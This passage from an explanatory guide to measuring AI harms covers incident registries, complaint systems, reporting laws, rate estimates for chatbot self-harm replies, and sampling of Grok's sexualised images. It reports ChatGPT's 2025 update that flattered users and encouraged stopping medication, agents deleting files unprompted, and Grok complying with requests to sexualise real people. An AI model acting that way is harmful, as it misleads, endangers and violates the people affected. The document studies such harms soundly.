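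One researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records. Excluding those records raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn that "no count in this paper estimates incidence, prevalence, vendor risk, or control efficacy". Companies that disclose their flaws appear in the records more often, and safeguards that work are seldom reported. The team's employer sells security products for agents and might gain from a longer list of failures, but the team's warning works against that interest.

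The registry is much more useful for finding gaps in tests. It contains 92 failures that involved no attacker. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a well-known test of agents' security, include an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a customer's files unprompted.

### Complaints, forms and audits by users

People who would never contact a newspaper may still complain to a regulator. In October 2025 the magazine Wired described about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT that it had obtained from the US Federal Trade Commission through a public records request. Many were about everyday problems such as cancelling a subscription, but at least seven people described delusions, paranoia or similar crises that they blamed on the chatbot. Complaints miss many cases, as they do with other kinds of consumer harm. In a 2021 paper on mass-market fraud in the United States, Keith Anderson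 found that fewer than 5% of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting form for each AI system. Anyone the system affects could describe a bad experience, and an administrator would look for patterns and act on them. The model is the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, where reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, stood out after COVID-19 vaccination and led to further study. A hospital could collect similar reports about software that writes up doctors' appointments. Forty wrong notes about medicines taken on a schedule would point to a specific fault, while a single wrong note might be a fluke. Dai and colleagues know of no public form of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

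Without such a form, users report problems on social media. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and people soon posted examples of it praising conspiracy theories and encouraging users to stop their medication. OpenAI reversed the change about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault affected almost everyone and made for funny or alarming screenshots. A fault that gave a few hundred kidney patients bad advice about diet would affect far fewer people and wouldn't produce such screenshots.

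Users sometimes go further and test a product together. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Kingsley, 2023) summarises a study of four such efforts on Twitter. In three of them, most people contributed a single tweet, but the operator or a public authority still responded by examining the system. In the fourth, a few users noticed that the app Portrait AI seemed to turn people of colour white in its painted portraits, but no celebrity or news outlet took up the issue, and most users went on sharing their pictures.

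A complaint can draw a strong public response without being correct. Users accused Twitter's photo-cropping tool of favouring white faces, and in 2021 the company published its own tests, which found a 4% difference in that direction, and largely dropped automatic cropping. Users also accused Goldman Sachs of giving women less credit on the Apple Card, but New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Anyone could test the cropping tool by uploading photographs, whereas applicants for the card could only compare credit limits with their spouses and could not see what else differed between them.

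### Mining social media

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to search such posts systematically. The team collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dated January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 about harms from AI, summarised each one and extracted short phrases such as "API token leaks". It then merged similar phrases and sorted the most common ones into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The team did not give the model an existing list of harms, so the categories came from the posts.

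This method found several harms missing from the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. Delivery drivers and data labellers complained of unpredictable pay algorithms, and office workers described correcting the mistakes of AI tools that managers had imposed too early. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over a chatbot companion that a company had changed or withdrawn. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good, and both peaks appeared within days. News-based databases would probably have missed most of this grief, because a single user's loss isn't newsworthy.

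Two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Of the accepted posts, 35 concerned a harm from AI, so about 170,000 of the 575,000 may not belong, although a later sorting step should remove some of them. The reported recall, or share of true cases that the model accepted, is 97%, which implies that one of the 50 rejected posts was a true case. But the model rejected about ten times as many posts as it accepted. If one in 50 of all the rejected posts was a true case, the model missed up to 100,000, and recall across the whole collection would be nearer 80%. A single post is weak evidence for either figure, and checking more of the rejected posts would take little effort and give a more reliable estimate.

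The collection also includes fears, such as one person's terror that deleted chatbot conversations might leak, which is real distress but not evidence of a leak. General frustration appears in 45% of posts, and much of it is ordinary inconvenience, which the AI Incident Database leaves out. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so a harm to elderly patients could be widespread but barely appear in the posts. Most of the team worked at Google and used its Gemini model to sort the complaints, so outsiders have good reason to rerun the analysis with another company's model.

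### What companies must report

Companies often know about harms that nobody has posted or published, and a few laws now require them to tell the authorities.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, such as a death | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
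| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, with related duties for deployers | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models | Catastrophic harm, dangerous security breaches, loss of control and some deception by models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | Broadly similar incidents | The state, within 72 hours |

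Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. An amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports until those duties apply.

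These laws leave out many of the harms in this section. SB 53 treats harm as catastrophic only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. A death like Adam Raine's would fall far below that threshold, even if a court found that ChatGPT had caused it. In Europe, the same death would arguably count as a serious incident under Article 55, but the public might never hear of the report. Mengesha and colleagues note that European reports go to different bodies, none of which has to combine or publish them, and that neither American law requires public disclosure. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and provides for only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

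Keeping incident reports secret can be useful because a report may describe a security hole that is still open, and because companies may admit more if they don't expect it to be made public. But regulators can still publish part of what they collect. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes the data with some details removed.

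### From a pile of reports to a question

A researcher can narrow down a few hundred reports as follows. The example is a set of complaints that software for scoring recorded job interviews makes no allowance for disabilities. Rowe and colleagues found some similar complaints.

1. Search at least one news-based database and one source closer to the people affected, including local-language terms. Keep a link and a quotation for every case.
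2. Choose the unit of counting, here one applicant in one interview, and merge reports that share a source, a date and a company.
3. Separate people who say the software rejected them from people who fear that it will, and from researchers who showed that it could.
4. Go through the six filters and write down who is probably missing. Applicants who never learned that software scored them will be, so a low number of complaints is no reassurance.
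5. Put the suspicion into the form that Mengesha and colleagues recommend, which names the people at risk, what exposes them, the harm to count and the period. For example, among applicants with a stammer whose recorded interviews this product scores, how many does it reject in a year? If most reports fit only part of the question, it is probably too narrow.
6. Add a comparison and decide in advance what would count against the complaint. Here the comparison is with equally qualified applicants who speak fluently, and similar rejection rates in a large enough sample would be evidence that the software does not penalise a stammer.

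## Estimating how common a harm is

An incident database might list 20 cases involving a chatbot one year and 60 the next. The chatbot may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or newspapers may be paying it more attention. The count cannot separate these explanations, because it multiplies three quantities together:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms recorded

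Exposure is the number of people, uses or decisions in which the harm could have occurred, and the harm rate is the number of harms divided by the exposure. If a million people use a chatbot, it harms one in 1,000 of them, and 2% of those harms reach an incident database, the database will contain 20 incidents. That count rises to 60 if the chatbot gains two million users, if it harms three in 1,000 users, or if more attention from journalists means that 6% of the harms reach the database. The number of people harmed triples in the first two cases but stays the same in the third.

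Crashes of self-driving cars show the difference between a count and a rate. Using the crash reports that American companies must file, Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crashes involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, an increase of 90%. But the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5.

The 2025 mileage is uncertain because nobody had published it. Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from the mileage reported by Waymo, the largest American operator, and Waymo's share of the industry. They had two figures for that share, 49% (of miles) and 68% (of crash reports), and averaged the resulting estimates. The first figure alone gives about 234 million miles and 4.4 crashes per million miles, and the second gives 137 million miles and 7.5 crashes per million. The crash rate falls with either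 figure, so the finding holds despite the uncertainty. It doesn't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers, which would require a crash rate for people on the same roads.

### Asking a question that has a rate as its answer

Mengesha and colleagues phrase every such question the same way: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The subject and opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm. There can be several valid questions about the same worry. Someone concerned about chatbots and suicide could count conversations, adult users or teenagers, and each choice needs different data and may show a different trend.

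The researcher then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence available for each.

| Tier | Where the number comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Miles driven by self-driving cars |
| 3 | A range suggested by experts | Wrongful arrests after a mistaken face recognition match |
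| 4 | No estimate | AI-assisted data breaches at large financial firms |

A researcher should stop at the fourth tier when experts cannot agree, or when the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest. Data on breaches show why declining to answer can be the right result. In Verizon's annual survey, recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while those in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, so someone who needed a trend could have reported either a fall or a rise. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall at large firms mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations gave Verizon their data.

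If both estimates are good enough, the direction of each trend puts the harm in one of four categories.

| | Harm rate rising | Harm rate falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

Anything too uncertain to place is "unclassifiable". The labels describe only the direction of change, so a "mitigating" harm can still hurt more people every year if exposure grows faster than the rate falls, as happened with the self-driving cars.

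### Chatbots and self-harm

The figure of 4 million conversations given earlier, in which chatbots encouraged American users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them, comes from the main example in Mengesha and colleagues, which compares 2025 with 2024. Whether such replies lead anyone to self-harm is a separate question about cause. No source had the totals, so the researchers built them up in three steps:

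1. They estimated the number of Americans using any chatbot in a given week from ChatGPT's worldwide user numbers, the American share of its users (about 18%) and its share of web traffic to chatbots. The result was 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied the weekly users by 0.15%, the share who, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. For December 2025 that is about 365,000 conversations a week. Adding up the weeks gave the exposure for each year.
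3. They multiplied the exposure by the share of bad replies, which they took from OpenAI's tests of whichever model ChatGPT used by default. They put it at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September after GPT-5 came out, and 8% from October, when OpenAI updated that model.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
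| Conversations with harmful replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The last figure is 1.67 divided by 3. The paper prints this division inverted, as 3/1.7, but its answer, 0.55, is about right. Harmful conversations increased by 1.6 million while the rate nearly halved, which makes the harm "mitigating". A reader who saw only the increase in conversations would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous to people in crisis, while one who saw only the fall in the rate might think the problem was going away.

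Mengesha and colleagues took the 0.15% figure, which describes ChatGPT users worldwide in late 2025, and applied it to American users of all chatbots throughout both years. The rate may well differ for other products. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and are popular with teenagers, had 45 million monthly users in 2025, and nothing suggests that its users raise the subject of suicide at the same rate as people who use ChatGPT for work. ChatGPT's share of chatbot users also fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, so the 2025 estimate depends more on the assumption that the rate is the same for other chatbots.

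An error in the 0.15% figure does not affect the harm rate, however. Doubling the figure would double both the exposure and the number of harmful conversations, so the ratios of harmful conversations to exposure would stay at 60% and 33%. User numbers affect the rate only by giving some months more weight than others. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's grading of its own models.

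OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The 60% is therefore probably too high, as are the totals of 2.4 and 4 million. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the tests, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. OpenAI also counts a reply as bad if it falls short of what the company wants the model to do, so some bad replies are not dangerous. The clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

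The trend is more trustworthy than the totals, because dividing one year's figure by the other's cancels any exaggeration that inflates both by the same factor. OpenAI reports that faulty replies in real use fell by about 65% after it updated GPT-5. This is close to the result of its automated tests, where the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%. But when clinicians compared the updated model with its predecessor, GPT-4o, they found only 52% fewer undesired answers, whereas a drop from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%. Applying the clinicians' figure to every month after July 2025 gives about 5 million harmful conversations for the year and a rate of just over 40%, which is still a fall, but by a third instead of nearly half.

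Yearly totals also don't show when the harm occurred. On the same inputs, about four fifths of the harmful conversations in 2025 took place before August. The monthly number would have fallen from roughly 600,000 in July to 130,000 in December, even as more people used chatbots, and the rate also ended the year far below its July level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period. Quarterly figures would have led to a different headline here.

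The paper treats the harm estimates as accurate to within a factor of 2 and the exposure estimates as accurate to within a factor of 1.5. The estimate of 4 million harmful conversations therefore has a range of 2 to 8 million. A computer drew thousands of random values from these ranges and classified each result. The paper gives weights of 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

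On these inputs, the probability that the rate fell is about 82%, which is higher than the 58.6% weight on mitigating. The rate falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in roughly 14% and barely moves in the rest. Mengesha and colleagues classify only the difference between 82% and 14%, about 68%, which they divide between mitigating and escalating. They call the remainder unclassifiable. They chose this adjustment to express less certainty when the evidence points both ways, and a journalist quoting the weights should explain it.

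The ranges are judgments. The harm estimate was calculated from the exposure, so errors the two share should cancel, but the method draws harm and exposure independently, which may make the ranges too wide. They may also be too narrow, because a factor of 2 barely allows for the possibility that test scores poorly predict what happens in real conversations.

### When nobody can count the exposure

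Deliberate harms are harder to put on this scale, because criminals don't disclose how often they attempt them. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how many Americans lost money to investment scams that used faked video, images or voices. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but victims often can't tell whether a video was fake, and most never file a complaint.

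The exposure could be the number of people scammers can reach online, which is about 249 million American adults and hardly changes. By that measure, the rate of reported fraud rose by half. The exposure could also be the number of approaches scammers made. If those doubled, the rate fell by a quarter, and people may be getting better at spotting fakes. Someone deciding whether public warnings work needs the second denominator, but no one has counted it. Mengesha and colleagues left the question unclassified, which is more useful than a confident answer based on the wrong denominator.

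### Testing whether one group reports more than its share

Complaints can sometimes show whether a product harms one group more often than others, even when the total number of harms is unknown. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test that needs only the reports and the make-up of the population exposed. It flags a group whose share of the reports is more than β times its share of that population.

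The step from reports to harm takes a little algebra. For any set of people, the number of reports equals the number of people, times their harm rate, times the number of reports per harm. Dividing this expression for the group by the same expression for everyone gives:

(share of reports ÷ share of population) = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the average rate, and relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number. If their product is at least β and relative reporting is at most b, relative risk is at least β/b. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, relative risk is at least 1.4, so the group suffers the harm at least 40% more often than average.

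Suppose 100,000 people apply for loans, software wrongly rejects 5,000 of them, and 1,000 reports come in, one for every five wrongful rejections. A group that makes up 10% of applicants sends 175 of the reports, or 17.5%, which is 1.75 times its share of applicants. To estimate how many of the group's 10,000 members were wrongly rejected, we need to know how likely they are to report a wrongful rejection.

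| Relative reporting | Harms behind the 175 reports | Group's harm rate | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 875 | 8.75% | 1.75 |
| 1.25 | 700 | 7% | 1.40 |
| 1.75 | 500 | 5% | 1.00 |
| 2.50 | 350 | 3.5% | 0.70 |

The reports are the same in every row. In the third row, the group is harmed no more often than anyone else. In the last, it is harmed less often but is more likely to report harm, perhaps because a campaign group circulated the form among its members. The opposite error is harder to notice. If software harms recent immigrants twice as often as other people but they are half as likely to report it, their share of the reports matches their share of the population, and the test detects no disparity.

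Researchers cannot learn the relative reporting from the reports alone. They could get some idea of it by surveying a random sample of users about whether they had the problem and whether they reported it. Without a survey, a researcher can at least state the value of b at which the finding disappears, which equals the measured over-representation. Readers can then judge whether a group might plausibly be 1.75 times as likely as the average to report a problem they have had.

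Reports arrive over time, and an analyst who repeatedly checks them for a disparity will eventually find one by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore use tests that stay valid however often one looks. The most useful test works like a series of bets against the assumption that a group is below the threshold. In the loan example, the test starts with one unit of money for the group. A report from a member might multiply the money by 1.41, and a report from anyone else might multiply it by 0.91. If members send no more than 17.5% of reports, the money does not grow on average, so a large sum is strong evidence that they send more. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 29 groups to at most 10%, the test flags a group when its money reaches 290 units. The actual test adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

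Dai and colleagues tried the betting test on American reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination. They compared the reports in 29 groups defined by age and sex with the people vaccinated, and replayed the reports in the order they arrived. With β = 2, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. American regulators added a warning to the vaccines in late June. This comparison somewhat overstates the test's advantage, because Dai and colleagues knew which side effect to look for. In March 2021 someone would first have had to pick myocarditis out of all the other complaints.

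The second trial used simulated reports instead of real ones like the vaccine reports. Dai and colleagues used data on 183,000 people who applied for mortgages at three of the largest American lenders in 2019, and defined the harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They sorted the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and simulated who would report a refusal.

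| Who reports in the simulation | Highest relative reporting of any group | Reports needed before the first flag (β = 1.4) | True relative risk of the first group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 1.4 | 1,542 | 1.77 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 2.3 | 1,073 | 1.72 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 2.7 | 718 | 1.68 |

In each case the betting test found a group that did suffer the harm more often than average, but the formula did not guarantee this. When relative reporting can reach 2.7, a β of 1.4 guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.52, so a flagged group could suffer the harm much less often than average. The test did well because the groups it flagged were not the ones that over-reported most. In one setting, a quicker and less strict version of the test flagged groups with an average relative risk of 1.05. The neighbouring settings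 gave 1.47 and 1.58, so the 1.05 may be a misprint, but a real failure of the test would produce a similar figure.

The choice of exposure is a problem here too. Dai and colleagues divided the number of financially healthy applicants refused in each group by the group's total number of applicants. A group with unusually many healthy applicants would therefore have a high "harm rate" even if lenders refused healthy applicants from every group at the same rate. Dividing by the number of healthy applicants would remove this problem, if that number were known.

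Requiring stronger proof also takes more reports. With β set to 1.8, the betting test needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports, depending on who reported. The test takes longer to flag a small group than a large one that is equally over-represented. A hospital's complaint form may never collect enough reports about patients with a rare condition, so the test's failure to flag them is very weak evidence that they are not being harmed.

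### Sampling what a product produces

Researchers who can see a product's output can estimate how common a harm is without relying on reports. They draw a random sample, count the harmful items and scale that count up to the full output. This was possible with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because it replies to users in public on the social network X. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates how many sexualised images resulted.

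The Center drew 20,000 images at random from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. Software classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. With the software's help, staff also identified 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, and reviewed these by hand. Scaling these counts up to all 4.6 million images gives an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

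Anyone can use the Center's figures to calculate the margin of error due to chance. For a share p in a sample of n, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.65 and n = 20,000, the margin is 0.66 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 64.3% to 65.6% for the share and 2.97 to 3.03 million for the total. The estimate for children is based on far fewer cases, so its interval is wider relative to the estimate, at about 19,000 to 28,000.

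For rare harms, the margin of error as a percentage of the estimate is roughly 200 divided by the square root of the number of cases found. It is about 20% either way with 100 cases and 40% with 25. Even a sample of 20,000 with no cases is compatible with a rate of up to three in 20,000, which would have meant about 700 images on X.

These intervals assume that the software made no mistakes. The Center reports an F1 score of 95%, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really were sexualised) and recall (the share of sexualised images that the software flagged). That score could mean that the software caught every sexualised image but 10% of its flags were wrong, in which case the true total would be about 2.7 million. It could also mean that all its flags were right but it missed 10% of the sexualised images, in which case the total would be about 3.3 million. That range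 is ten times as wide as the one from sampling, so publishing precision and recall separately would have helped much more than a larger sample.

### What the Grok estimate counts

The definition of a harm affects the estimate even more than the classifier does. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted any photorealistic image of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. Its researchers did not collect the users' prompts or the original photographs, so they say they cannot tell how many people had consented, how many originals were already sexualised, or how many images began with a photograph.

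Other accounts dropped these qualifications. The OECD's entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), with text written by a language model, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual.

Two other teams measured related things and got very different results. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used one model to find images of women and another to classify those images as sexual or not. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studied a later period and covered the requests as well as the images.

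| | Period | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised image of any person, including swimwear | 65% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised image of a woman | At least 41% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | A user explicitly asks for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complies | About 3% of conversations that produced an image |

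The first two estimates cover nearly the same days, and Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images, 26 times as many as the Center. Chance therefore explains little of the 24-point gap. Part of it comes from counting only women, and part from the different software and the newspaper's intention to err on the low side. The Center is a campaign group that Musk had sued over earlier research, so a second estimate from a newspaper is valuable. It supports the claim that Grok posted well over a million sexualised images in less than two weeks, but does not show whether the total was nearer 2 or 3 million.

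The drop to 3% has at least two possible causes, and the figures cannot separate them. X had restricted the feature in January, so abuse may have become rarer. The later study also used a much stricter definition, closer to harm in the sense of a setback to someone's interests. The Center would count a picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit, but Fontana and colleagues would not. Applying both definitions to both periods would show how much of the drop was real.

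Conger and colleagues also report how many images Grok posted before the surge, which the other two studies do not. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days, 14 times as many. Even if the share of sexualised images had stayed the same, their number would have risen fourteenfold.

### When a rare harm meets an imperfect classifier

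Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million of Grok's public conversations. Of these, 51,477 produced an image, and the team could still retrieve the images for 50,041. A model flagged 2,643 conversations as abusive, and a researcher checked each one and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding those lowers the rate to 2.94%.

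Without the human check, the estimate would have been 5.3%, nearly twice as high. The model wrongly flagged only about 2.3% of the harmless conversations, but there were so many harmless conversations that these mistakes made up 42% of its flags. An estimate depends more on the false positive rate when the harm is rare. In the Center's sample, where only about a third of the images were harmless, the same error rate would have added less than one percentage point to the estimate.

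This also casts doubt on the 0.15% that OpenAI published for suicidal planning or intent. If its detection system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, two thirds of that figure would be false positives. OpenAI says it accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, and that small changes in measurement can have a large effect on estimates of such rare events.

Human review has limits as well. Three researchers labelled the same 200 conversations and agreed substantially but not completely, often because they could not tell whether a picture showed a real person or counted as intimate. Only one person reviewed the 2,643 flagged conversations, to spare others from seeing them, and a different reviewer would probably have kept a somewhat different number. The team's estimate that 22.7% of the people targeted were private individuals is also unreliable, because when two researchers checked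 how the model had classified people's public roles, it was right only 52% of the time.

Missing pictures are another source of error. Users or X had probably deleted many of the 1,436 pictures that the team couldn't retrieve, and people are more likely to delete an abusive picture than a harmless one. If none of the conversations with missing pictures was abusive, the rate among all 51,477 conversations is 3.0%, and if all of them were, it is 5.8%. The true rate is probably closer to 3.0%, but giving both figures takes only one line and saves readers from guessing.

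The team's sampling method may also have skewed its estimate. Its test accounts opened Grok's page of replies at random times and took the latest 20 or so conversations, however busy Grok was, so conversations from quiet hours were more likely to be selected than those from busy hours. If abuse is concentrated in busy hours, the study would underestimate it. Researchers could correct for this by recording how fast new replies appeared at each visit and weighting busy hours accordingly.

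A rate per conversation is also a poor guide to how many people are responsible. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4% of those who had asked Grok for an image. Nine of those users accounted for a fifth of the cases. Suspending their accounts might lower the rate noticeably without making Grok any less likely to produce such pictures when other users ask for them.

All three studies cover only what Grok posted publicly. According to Conger and colleagues, the restrictions that X announced in January did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Nobody outside the company can randomly sample those images.

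## Getting access to a system and the legal risks

Researchers can get part of the evidence that companies hold by the routes below, and often need more than one.

| Route | What researchers see | What stays hidden | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | The product as customers get it | Earlier versions, internal settings and the parts around the model | A subscription and staff time, and the company may close the account |
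| Paid programming interface | Replies to thousands of scripted prompts | The consumer product's own filters, memory and age checks | Fees by use or by the month |
| Automated collection of public pages | Whatever a system shows publicly | Private use and deleted pages | Programming, blocked access and perhaps a lawsuit |
| Data donated by users | Real use, including replies from versions since withdrawn | Everyone who did not volunteer | Recruitment, consent and secure storage |
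| Public-records request | A public body's contracts, manuals and test results, and sometimes its code | Most private companies' records, and whatever officials black out | Fees and months of waiting |
| Court documents | Internal messages and data that a company had to produce | Sealed material, and anything the parties never requested | Little for a reader, a great deal for whoever sues |
| Access granted by the company | Internal records or unreleased versions | Whatever the agreement leaves out | Some loss of independence |
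| Access through a regulator | Data that the law obliges a company to provide | Anything outside the approved request | Long applications and legal advice |

### Accounts and programming interfaces

The parts around a chatbot's model, including its hidden instructions (the system prompt), can change the reply a user gets. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical mental health chatbot that an employer provides for its staff. A worker types that she feels overwhelmed. A database supplies her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another firm's software classifies her as in crisis. A model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and her momentary stress leads to a formal report.

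A researcher who typed the same words into a new account might get a harmless answer, because the account would have no late-night messages on file. Even if the researcher got the alarming reply, they could not tell which part of the system had caused it. Neumann and Singh add that openly publishing the model does not solve this, because the other parts of the system can stay closed.

A programming interface, or API, lets a researcher's script send prompts directly to a model. The researcher can often choose a dated version and write the system prompt, which makes a test easier to repeat. But the results describe the model under those settings, which may differ from the app's. To find out what a teenager sees in the app, the researcher also has to run some of the prompts through an ordinary account. Companies also withdraw old versions, and it may then be impossible to run new tests on them.

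Long conversations cost far more than single prompts because the script usually resends the whole conversation with each new message. If every exchange adds k tokens (words or pieces of words), a conversation of n exchanges uses about k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. At 400 tokens per exchange, a conversation of 50 exchanges uses about 510,000 tokens, compared with 400 for a single exchange. A thousand such conversations would cost about $1,500 at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, before any discount for repeated text.

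Data from social networks can cost much more. X charges at least $5,000 a month for its "Pro" interface, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), although anyone can read the same posts one by one on the site. X, then called Twitter, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, a year later. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) points out that Meta has since agreed to new protections for teenagers in a legal settlement, and asks who will be able to check independently whether they work.

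### Pages, volunteers, public bodies and courts

Scraping, the automated collection of public pages, avoids the fee and worked for Grok's public replies. Most chatbots answer in private, which leaves little to scrape, so researchers need accounts. The company can restrict those accounts, as Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) note in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*.

Volunteers can fill some of this gap by downloading their ChatGPT history and giving it to a researcher, who then sees months of real conversation, including replies from models that no longer exist. But people who share their chats probably differ from those who don't, and people in crisis may not want to share theirs. The chats also contain private information about other people who have not agreed to share it.

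Public-records laws mostly cover government bodies, so they are useful for studying deployers such as police forces and welfare offices. In 2023, Wired and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports published an investigation of the model that Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for fraud checks. The city had released the actual model, so the journalists could run it. Such releases are rare, since officials often withhold code on the grounds that it is a supplier's trade secret.

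A court can order a company to produce records that it would never give a researcher. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to newspapers that were suing it over copyright. A random sample that large would greatly improve the estimates in the previous section, but the newspapers' lawyers and experts may use it only for the case. Outsiders see only what the parties quote in public filings, and each side picks quotations that support its case.

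Companies also invite researchers to test their systems. OpenAI runs a network of outside testers, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Like other auditors under contract, these testers have limited independence, because OpenAI selects them and commissions their work.

### Contracts and computer-misuse law

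People who open an account agree to the company's terms of service, which often forbid scraping, false profiles and attempts to bypass safety filters. Breaking the terms is a breach of contract. The company can close the account without going to court, and it can sue for losses.

In the United States, an anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to use a computer "without authorization" or to exceed the access one has. It also lets companies sue. Researchers long feared that breaking a website's terms would count as unauthorised access. Christian Sandvig and other academics challenged the Act in court because some of them wanted to create fictitious employers and jobseekers to test hiring sites for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates concluded that merely breaking such sites' terms would not be a crime under the Act, but other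 courts do not have to follow his decision.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act the next year in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use that database and the Act does not punish a bad motive. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. But it did not decide whether a written rule can close the gate, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

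Neither ruling protects researchers from a contract claim. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that the data company hiQ had probably not broken the Act by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year a court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

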